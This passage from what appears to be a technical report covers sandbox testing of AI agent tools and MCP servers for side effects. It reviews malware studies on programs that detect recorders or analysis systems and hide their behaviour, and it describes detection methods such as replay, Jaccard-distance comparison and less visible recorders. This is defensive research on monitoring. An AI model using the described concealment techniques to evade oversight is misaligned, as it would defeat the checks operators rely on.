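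| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Credentials | A calendar tool only lists events with one token, but also removes expired ones with a token that allows changes |
| Configuration | An editing tool keeps the old version of a file unless a setting turns backups off |
| Existing files | An export tool creates `report.csv`, or replaces the one already there |
| Operating system | A tool moves files to the recycle bin on Windows and deletes them outright on Linux |
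| Library versions | A new release of a library starts sending crash reports to its developer |
| Server replies | A backup tool deletes its oldest backup when the service replies that storage is full |
| Earlier calls | A second archive overwrites the first because both have the same name |
| A model called inside the tool | A mail tool asks a language model which messages are spam, and deletes whatever it lists |

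In the notation E(t, a, s), all of these conditions are part of the starting state *s*. A tester can restore files between runs, but can't restore a model that another company hosts and updates. The tester's best option is to repeat the call several times and record the model's version and answers.

Side effects often depend on whether a tool has credentials. Users often supply these as environment variables in their MCP server configuration file, as *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 1,210 of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry (6.4%) required a secret, such as an API key, before a user could connect. That count excludes optional secrets like `SYNC_TOKEN`.

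The side effects a tester sees also depend on the data in the sandbox. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested agents with eight MCP servers in benign and risky environments. The risky ones contained sensitive material, such as a Git history recording credential changes. No model had an unsafe run in a benign environment, while GPT-5.4's unsafe rate was between 19% and 27% in the three risky variants. The absence of unsafe runs in benign environments may largely follow from the design, since an agent can't leak secrets that aren't there. For the same reason, a tester who fills a sandbox with harmless data won't see whether an agent would leak secrets.

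### The same programs on millions of machines

*When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu et al., 2021) measured how much a program's behaviour varies between real computers. It used 7.6 million traces that an antivirus company collected from 5.4 million Windows machines during normal use in 2018. Nobody knew at the time whether the programs were harmful. The researchers labelled them the next year from antivirus results: 22,443 were benign, 2,424 malicious and 1,621 potentially unwanted. Each program had run on at least ten machines.

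The researchers counted the actions in each run, such as creating a file or changing a Windows setting, and compared runs of the same program on different machines within a week. They mainly measured variation with the interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles, because a few unusual runs hardly affect it. A piracy program called AutoPico created four files in 52 of its 62 runs, two files in six runs, and between 17 and 20 in the other four. The standard deviation is 3.67, but the interquartile range is zero because both percentiles are four files.

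| Programs | Median interquartile range, in actions | Share with a range above 0 | Share with a range above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8 | 83% | 57% |
| Potentially unwanted | 19.25 | 95% | 77% |
| Malicious | 59 | 99% | 92% |

(The paper's appendix gives 39 for malicious programs, but its text and figure give 59.)

The benign programs are the closest comparison for ordinary agent tools. Most of them varied by more than five actions, even under a measure that ignores unusual runs, so a single sandbox run is a poor guide to what such a program does elsewhere. The variation comes partly from the machines and partly from people using the programs in different ways, which corresponds to varying the arguments as well as the starting state. A count of actions also doesn't determine the consequence class, because eight extra actions could create eight temporary files or delete eight documents.

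Avllazagaj and colleagues also compared the objects of the actions, such as file names. For two runs with sets of names A and B, the Jaccard index is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one run writes `plan.md` and `ideas.md` and another writes `plan.md` and `budget.md`, they share one name out of three, so the index is 1/3. Across machines, the researchers found no complete value that all runs of a program shared, except for file extensions, even when the program was benign. Part of the reason is trivial. The researchers didn't remove details specific to each computer, such as the user's name in a path.

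When benign programs ran again on the same machine in a later week, most of these values did not change. A tester who repeats a call ten times in one sandbox may therefore see nearly identical traces and wrongly conclude that the tool behaves the same way everywhere. Avllazagaj and colleagues found that running malware on different machines was more informative than running it on different days.

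They recommend using between three and seven machines to find names and paths by which antivirus software could recognise a program. One distinctive file name is enough for that. But for 90% of the malware, it took 39 machines to see *all* the distinctive file names, even though the researchers added the most informative traces first and ignored names that appeared on only one machine. Assigning a consequence class is more like finding every name, because a single unseen deletion can make the label wrong.

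In another experiment, they built a profile of normal file writes from one random run of each benign program, and most other runs counted as anomalous against it. An allowlist based on one test run of a tool may well block a lot of legitimate behaviour on other machines.

The traces contain no network events, so the researchers couldn't measure how often a program sends data from only some machines. They expect network behaviour to vary more than the actions they measured.

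### Why a longer run adds little

Researchers can also look for missing behaviour by letting the program run for longer. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Every Second Count?* on about 86,000 malicious and 14,000 benign Windows programs. They recorded each program running for up to 15 minutes in an emulator with an internet connection and simulated user activity, then replayed the recording to find which pieces of code had run and when. They excluded about a tenth of the programs because these had done too little to count as a proper run.

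Most programs either stopped within two minutes or were still running after ten. About 98% of the code that ran during the 15 minutes had already run by the end of the second minute. System calls kept accumulating at a steady rate, but mostly from code that had run before. For example, a program that encrypts the files in a folder runs the same few instructions on each file, making more system calls each time.

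That 98% is a share of only the code that ran. A single run typically executed 10% to 40% of a program's code, and 21.6% overall. Extending the run from two minutes to 15 therefore added only about 0.4 percentage points (2% of 21.6%). Some of the remaining code may be unreachable, but much of it probably needs different inputs or conditions to run. A tester with 15 minutes would usually learn more from several short runs in different environments than from one long run.

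Network destinations are an exception. Küchler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rossow and colleagues, in which malware ran for an hour. The first five minutes revealed 95% of the network protocols but only 23.6% of the addresses that the malware contacted. A short run may therefore show that a tool sends data outside, but not every address it sends data to.

The two-minute figure also needs adjusting for other sandboxes. The emulator slowed programs by a factor of 1.4 to 3.7, so two minutes there correspond to roughly 30 to 90 seconds on a faster system. That is still much longer than the ten seconds the Package Analysis sandbox allows by default.

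Any practical run is too short to show what a tool will do next month. The tester can set the sandbox's clock forward, but outside services may change before that date arrives. One program in the data of Avllazagaj and colleagues, a version of `kuaizip`, stopped downloading other programs around the second week of April 2018 but continued its local actions. A tester who first ran it in May would not have seen any downloads.

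### Choosing which environments to test

The simplest design starts from a baseline and changes one condition at a time. If an effect appears, the tester knows which condition caused it. Ten conditions that are each on or off need 11 runs, one for the baseline and one for each change.

A well-stocked baseline is usually better than an empty one. Suppose the baseline for `archive_notes` is an empty folder and no token. Adding old notes reveals the deletion, but adding only a token reveals nothing, because the tool has no archive to upload. The upload requires both old notes and a token, so a tester who starts with old notes will find it by adding a token.

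Testing every combination would find all such interactions, but ten two-valued conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Pairwise testing is a compromise that uses a small set of runs in which every pair of conditions appears in all four possible ways: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Six runs are enough for ten conditions.

| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 |
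|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder contains old notes | – | on | on | on | – | – |
| `SYNC_TOKEN` is set | – | on | on | – | on | – |
| An archive already exists | – | on | on | – | – | on |
| Folder contains links to other files | – | on | – | on | on | – |
| Folder is on a network drive | – | on | – | on | – | on |
| Backup service returns an error | – | on | – | – | on | on |
| Clock is a month ahead | – | – | on | on | on | – |
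| Archiving library is newer | – | – | on | on | – | on |
| Machine uses another date format | – | – | on | – | on | on |
| An earlier call stopped halfway | – | – | – | on | on | on |

All ten conditions are off in the first run. Each condition is then on in three of the other five runs, and no two conditions have the same three. Any two sets of three runs out of five overlap, so every pair of conditions is on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each condition in a pair is also on at least once without the other. Runs 2 and 3 both combine old notes with a token, but the service returns an error in run 2, so the upload succeeds only in run 3.

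If an effect appears in a run with six conditions turned on, the tester can switch them off one at a time to find out which are necessary. A condition that stops the tool early, such as a full disk, should have its own run, because it would hide the effects of the other conditions.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, explains why small sets of runs often work. In one NASA application, 67% of the failures needed only one particular value to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and 98% at most three. No failure in the systems studied needed more than six. The guide warns, however, that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. The six runs above never combine old notes, a service error and an unfinished earlier call, so they would miss a deletion that happens only when all three are present. Covering every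 combination of three conditions takes 13 runs, still far fewer than 1,024.

These figures are for faults in ordinary software, and side effects may not follow the same pattern. Side effects are easier to test in one respect, though. Kuhn and colleagues point out that a tester normally has to know the correct output for every run to recognise a failure, whereas a tester who assigns consequence classes only has to record what happened and label it.

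Pairwise testing covers only the conditions the tester lists. The tester may find more in the server's configuration file, documentation and source code. The tester also has to reduce conditions with many possible values, such as dates and folder sizes, to a few representative values, much as Caruca reduces paths to a few filesystem states.

Each run should start from a known state. *MCPHunt* restarts every server and rebuilds the workspace before each task, including the file where one server stores its memory. But resetting after every call would hide any effect that depends on an earlier call, so some tests should make two or three calls before the reset.

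### Simulated services and their limits

Many conditions can't be set up without a credential, and a real service will reject a fake one. Testers usually send the tool's requests to a simulated service that accepts the fake credential and returns invented data. No real data leaves the sandbox, and the tester can vary the replies like any other condition.

The side effects a tool shows in a sandbox depend on the replies it gets from the simulated services. Suppose a tool deletes newsletters older than a year. If the simulated mailbox is always empty, or holds only three recent messages, the tool will search it, find nothing to delete and appear to be read-only. Similarly, if a backup tool deletes old backups when it receives a "storage full" reply, a simulated service that accepts every request will never trigger that deletion.

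Küchler and colleagues had a similar problem with Blackmoon, a malware family that steals banking details by inserting code into other programs. It exited quickly in their sandbox because none of the programs it targets were running there. Blackmoon didn't have to detect the sandbox to behave this way. An ordinary plug-in for a desktop program would also do very little on a machine without that program.

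For each type of request, a tester should therefore simulate at least a normal reply, an empty one, an error and one with many results. Recording replies from a real test account makes the simulated data more realistic, but recordings only cover requests that have already been made. If the tool sends a new request, the tester needs to extend the simulation or run the tool against the test account.

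Some server replies can't be predicted. If a tool downloads instructions or code from its developer's server, the developer can change them after the tests. A label based on last month's replies then describes a different program from the one the user is running, even though the installed version hasn't changed.

### Labels with conditions attached

Someone who tests `archive_notes` thoroughly will learn that it can upload files. With a single label, the tool belongs in the class "data sent outside", and the client will hold every call, including calls on an empty folder by users who have no sync token. A conditional label is more useful, and it can also record the environment in which the tester obtained it:

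```
Tool                 archive_notes 2.1, on Linux
Read only            if the folder has no old notes
Irreversible change  if it has old notes and SYNC_TOKEN is not set
Data sent outside    in all other cases
Tested with          archiving library 3.4, simulated backup service,
                     clock set to today and one month ahead
```

The client puts each call in the most serious class by default, which is enough to hold it, and must prove that no token is present before treating the call as less serious.

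This means the client must be able to check each condition just before the call. A client that starts the server on the user's machine can check which environment variables it passed on, and it can usually list the files in a local folder. A client can't inspect the settings of a server that someone else hosts. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* found that 3,007 of the 18,770 registered servers (16%) had a remote address but no public package or source code. For these servers, the client would have to treat most conditions as unknown and apply the default class.

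The condition must also remain true until the call finishes. If the client finds no old notes and a synchronisation program then copies some into the folder, the tool will delete them even though the call was labelled read-only. To prevent this, the client could lock the folder or give the tool a fixed copy of it. Any change to the tool, its libraries or the operating system also takes the call outside the tested conditions, at least until someone repeats the tests.

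MCP's current annotations are fixed descriptions of a tool, so they can't express side effects that depend on the machine, the data or the time. Model Context Protocol describes `openWorldHint` as the annotation that depends most on where a server runs, since "external" may mean outside the machine or outside a company's network. A group of companies working on the annotations plans to discuss whether to evaluate some of them when a tool is used instead of declaring them in advance.

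Conditions don't remove the basic weakness of test runs. Let *C* be a condition and S_C(t) the set of starting states in which it holds. The tool's reach under that condition is

Reach_C(t) = ⋃ E(t, a, s), over all *a* in A(t) and all *s* in S_C(t)

This set is no larger than Reach(t), but the tester still sees only part of it. For example, the tool might also accept a token from a settings file that the tester never created.

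Enforcing a condition is therefore safer than checking it. An operator who doesn't want uploads can start the server without `SYNC_TOKEN` and block its network access, so that a token in a forgotten settings file can't cause an upload. Some services offer a similar control, such as the read-only mode in GitHub's MCP server, which about 17% of its users have turned on. The best conditions for a label are those the operator can set in this way. The contents of a folder or the replies of a remote service are harder to control, so when the class depends on them, staging the call or asking the user is more reliable than a label.

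## Tools that behave differently when observed

Even if a sandbox has the same files, settings and credentials as a user's machine, it also contains a recorder. In the notation E(t, a, s), the recorder is part of the starting state *s*. A tool may behave differently when the recorder is present, whether or not the tool's developer intended that.

### Innocent causes

Many continuous integration services, which build and test software automatically, set an environment variable called `CI`. Programs can check for it and turn off progress bars, questions or usage statistics. A tester who runs an MCP server on such a service could therefore record no network traffic from a tool that reports its usage when it runs on any ordinary machine.

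Programs also check whether they are connected to a terminal, where a person could answer a question. Normally, `rm` asks before deleting a write-protected file if it has a terminal and deletes the file without asking if it doesn't. A tester who runs a skill's script by hand may see the question and answer "no", while an agent that runs the same script without a terminal loses the file. The safest approach is to start each tool exactly as the agent's client would.

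Recording can also slow a tool so much that the services it contacts time out. *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware* (Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti) reports that recording every processor instruction slowed an emulator so much that servers timed out and some malware could no longer communicate with them. *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues) reports that compressing a one-kilobyte file took 1.6 seconds with a light system call recorder, 4.3 seconds in the emulator Anubis, and 77.3 seconds in the detailed mode of Ether, another analysis system. A tool whose service closes idle connections after 30 seconds might work under the first two and fail under the third. The trace would then contain the failed connection but not what the tool normally does after connecting. Timing the call with and without the recorder is a simple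 way to find this problem.

### How often malware hides from analysis

Some malware looks for signs of an analysis system and, if it finds any, exits or does something harmless. Estimates of how common this is vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things.

In *BareCloud*, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel (2014) compared how 110,005 samples from 2013 behaved in three analysis systems and on ordinary computers with no recorder in the operating system. They scored how much each sample's lasting effects in the analysis systems differed from those on the ordinary computer, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (completely different), and counted samples scoring above 0.84 as evasive. Of the 5,835 evasive samples (5.3% of the total), 2,530 made lasting changes on the ordinary computer but none in any of the three analysis systems.

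That 5.3% isn't an estimate for malware in general, because Kirat and colleagues chose the samples partly by how active they had been in Anubis. The threshold was also strict. On 230 samples they had classified by hand, it produced no false alarms but caught only about 40% of the evasive ones.

Other studies count the techniques a program uses to detect or obstruct analysis, whether or not its side effects change. *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 92 techniques and analysed 45,375 malware samples from 2010 to 2019. It describes the increase in evasive samples over the decade as slight, at 12%. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) analysed 183,340 programs and found at least one technique in over 40% of the malware collected in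 2020, up from about 30% in 2016.

| Study | Malware samples | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirat and colleagues | 110,005 from 2013 | A large difference between an ordinary computer and three analysis systems | 5.3% |
| Lindorfer and colleagues | 1,686 from 2010–2011 | A larger difference between sandboxes than between runs in one sandbox | 25.6% |
| Maffia and colleagues | Those collected in 2020 | Use of at least one of 53 techniques | Over 40% |

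Programs can use these techniques for ordinary reasons, and Maffia and colleagues found four that are also common in benign software. For example, many programs count the processors to decide how many tasks to run at once, which can look like an attempt to identify a sandbox. Malware can also check for a sandbox and then ignore the result, in which case the trace is as informative as any other.

### Why these rates do not apply to agent tools

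All these percentages are shares of malware, and most developers of agent tools have no reason to hide what their tools do. If 1% of tools were malicious and 40% of those looked for a sandbox, only 0.4% of all tools would do so. To calculate the real figure this way, we would need to know how many tools are malicious and whether they look for sandboxes as often as Windows malware does.

There are reasons to expect malicious agent tools to behave differently from the malware in these studies. Malware authors have had years to study well-known sandboxes, and much of the malware studied is compiled and hard to inspect. Many MCP servers are readable Python or JavaScript, so code that checks for a sandbox may be easier to notice. Many users also run agent tools in containers or virtual machines, and a malicious tool that stopped working there would lose some of its intended targets. Malware authors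 seem to have faced the same problem. Maffia and colleagues found that checks for virtual machines had become less common, and they suggest this is because so many companies now run their servers on virtual machines.

Sandbox evasion could also become more common if operators began to rely on sandbox results. Few operators run these tests now, so an attacker gains little by hiding from them. If a clean trace were enough to exempt a tool from approval, attackers would have much more to gain.

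The study of 98,380 skills found suspected dormant code, which is indirect evidence of concealment. But code that waits for a production machine doesn't have to detect a recorder. It could look for a company's database or a particular user instead. Either way, it would stay dormant in a sandbox.

### Comparing runs under different recorders

A tester who suspects that a tool behaves differently when monitored can run the same call in environments with different monitoring and compare the effects. But the effects may also differ for many other reasons, such as the time of the run or a server's reply.

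Balzarotti and colleagues detected programs that behave differently when observed by giving them the same inputs on two systems, a method they published in 2010. They first ran the program on a reference system and logged its system calls and the answers it received. They then ran it in an analysis system, which returned the logged answers instead of its own whenever the program read a file, a Windows setting, the clock or data from the network. The analysis system flagged the program if it still made a substantially different series of system calls. The comparison allowed brief differences, because small delays can change the number or order of calls without changing what the program does.

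The researchers tested ten malware samples that were not supposed to contain checks for virtual machines. Five of the ten behaved differently on two systems with identical Windows installations when run without the logged answers, but none did when run with them. The system also flagged all ten samples in a second group, chosen because their packing software was known to detect the emulator or fail in it.

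The second group shows how hard it is to infer intent. One of its samples ran normally in Anubis but stopped with an internal error in the other system, VMware. Its author may have wanted to block analysis, or the packing software may have been incompatible with VMware.

Replaying answers would suit an agent tool that mostly reads from a remote service, because the tester could give it the same replies in every run. Replay is harder when the tool starts other programs, which the prototype by Balzarotti and colleagues could not follow. A tool that checks for suspicious files or settings receives the reference system's answers during replay, so it behaves as it did there. The tester sees behavior the tool would otherwise have hidden, but can't tell from the replay that the tool was checking.

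### A worked example with the Jaccard distance

Lindorfer and colleagues run each program several times in each sandbox, without using replay, and check whether the differences between sandboxes are larger than the ordinary variation within one. They measure the differences with the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the Jaccard index.

Suppose when `strace` is recording `archive_notes`, the tool creates an archive and deletes the originals. With a less visible recorder, it also uploads the archive. The runs share two of three effects, so the distance between them is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

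Whether 1/3 means anything depends on repeated runs. For two environments X and Y, let D(X, Y) be the largest distance between a run in X and a run in Y. Let W(X) be the largest distance between two runs in X, and W(Y) the same for Y. Then

score(X, Y) = D(X, Y) − max(W(X), W(Y))

| Three runs under `strace` | Three runs with the other recorder | D | Larger W | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uploads | Three uploads | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
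| No uploads | Two uploads | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

In the second row, the upload is missing from one run even though the recorder is the same. The backup service may have been briefly unavailable, which could also explain the missing uploads under `strace`. The tester therefore has no good evidence that the recorder caused the difference.

In their main test, Lindorfer and colleagues ran each of 1,686 malware samples three times in each of four sandboxes. For 431 samples, the difference in behavior between at least one pair of sandboxes scored above their threshold of 0.4. They would have flagged 990 samples (58.7%) if they had counted every sample whose lasting changes differed at all between any two runs. About a quarter of the samples varied even between runs in the same sandbox.

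Three runs per environment may not be enough to rule out chance. Suppose an upload fails at random half the time, whatever the environment. With four environments and three runs in each, there is about a 14% chance that the upload will succeed every time in at least one environment and fail every time in at least one other. With ten runs in each, the chance falls to about one in 90,000.

The distance also treats all effects as equally important, which is a problem for consequence classes. The extra upload by `archive_notes` gives a distance of 1/3, below the threshold of 0.4. If the tool made 20 file changes in every run, the same upload would give a distance of only 1/21. Kirat and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the *kinds* of thing affected, such as files and network addresses, before comparing the details. A run with network activity then differs from a run without it at the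 first level, however many files they share. Their final score still averages over all the levels, so a single upload may not stand out.

The tester can compare consequence classes directly, without computing a distance. If the upload appears in any environment, the tool can send data outside, so the comparison is more useful for deciding how much to trust runs in which nothing happened. If a serious effect appears consistently under one recorder and never under another, clean traces from the second recorder are weak evidence that a tool is harmless.

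### What a comparison cannot show

A comparison fails if the tool recognises every test environment, because it will then behave equally well in all of them and score zero. The four sandboxes that Lindorfer and colleagues used had similar network connections, so a program that recognised these could have hidden its behaviour in all four. Adding more sandboxes helps only if they differ in whatever the tool checks.

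A high score doesn't show that a tool is hiding anything, either. Lindorfer and colleagues examined 185 samples by hand and found that 43 behaved differently in at least one sandbox. Only 23 were evading one of the recorders. Of the other 20, ten needed a Microsoft software framework that only one sandbox had, four didn't work on German Windows, and six depended on other details of the installation.

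Changing only the recorder helps show whether a tool reacts to being observed. Two of the four sandboxes used the same copy of Windows with different recorders, and 252 of the 1,686 samples (15%) scored above the threshold for that pair. Between two sandboxes with the same recorder but different copies of Windows, the figure was as low as 58 (3.4%). The researchers attribute the 15% to evasion, but some of it could come from timeouts, since one recorder was much slower.

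### Less visible recorders and more realistic environments

One remedy is to move the recorder out of the tool's reach. Kirat and colleagues compare the contents of the disk before and after a run and capture network traffic outside the machine. Using an earlier system called BareBox, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel ran 42 malware samples known to do nothing in virtual or emulated environments, and all 42 showed malicious behaviour on real hardware. This is good evidence that the method works on such samples, but not that it works on every program that hides its behaviour.

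Less visible recording also collects less information. BareCloud has no component inside the operating system, so it can't record which programs started or which files they read, and it would miss code that ran without leaving a lasting change. The tester could use a detailed recorder for most runs, repeat some of them with outside recording only, and investigate any unexplained file or connection in the repeated runs.

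Tools can still detect outside recording. Kirat and colleagues acknowledge that unusual hardware or the absence of a real user could reveal their system, and that malware can wait until the run ends. Balzarotti and colleagues consider it hard to make an emulator undetectable, partly because emulation always takes extra time.

A realistic environment makes a sandbox harder to recognise and also reveals behaviour unrelated to concealment. Kirat and colleagues added saved passwords, browser history and documents to their test machines. For an agent tool, the tester could add a project with a plausible history, a mailbox with several months of messages and canaries that look like real passwords. Realistic files also help when testing skills, because the model that reads a skill may act differently if the files are obviously fake.

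A sandbox has to stop malicious programs from attacking other people, but Lindorfer and colleagues point out that malware may notice the restrictions. Testers still shouldn't open the network completely, because that would make the test more realistic but expose other people to attack.

### Recording during actual use

Another remedy is to keep the recorder running when the agent uses the tool for real work. A tool that suppresses its harmful effects whenever it detects a recorder will then suppress them during real work too. If it fails to detect the recorder, the effects will appear in the trace.

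This works only if the recorder is always on and looks the same to the tool as it did during testing. A tool could schedule a task that does the harm after recording stops, although the trace would show the tool creating that task. A recorder that only logs events will report an upload after the data has gone, so recording alone isn't enough to prevent leaks or irreversible effects.

Recording every call in detail also adds a lot of overhead. A lighter recorder that covers file changes, new programs and network connections may be a reasonable compromise. Neither kind of recorder can observe a server running on someone else's machine.

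### How concealment affects the three views

Concealment is most damaging to profiling in advance. A profile uses one recorded run to predict many real calls of the same kind, but if a tool reacts to the recorder, its recorded runs are not a reliable guide to its unrecorded calls, no matter how many runs are recorded. A public profiling service would be especially vulnerable, because anyone can submit programs to it and study the results. Profiles remain useful for tools written in good faith and for tools that will run under the same recorder in real use.

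Under the rule that traces count only as positive evidence, a tool that hides its behaviour does no more damage than an untested path. Concealment does, however, weaken the statistical case for relaxing the rule. In the guided tests by Li and colleagues, a clean result reduced a 50% chance of harm to about 4%. The remaining chance would be higher if some harmful skills recognised the sandbox and always passed.

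| Harmful skills that hide from the test | Chance of harm after a clean result |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 40% | 31% |

A difference in a tool's behavior between environments can't raise the tool's class on its own, because it isn't a side effect. An operator could still reasonably hold the tool's calls until someone finds the cause.

Checking or confining each real call is the least vulnerable to concealment. In staged execution, the client applies the changes the person approved without running the tool again, so if the tool behaves well while staged, only those good changes take effect. This protection is lost if the client uses a trial run for approval and then repeats the call without staging. Confinement can make concealment counterproductive, because an allowlist built from test runs blocks whatever the tool hid during them.
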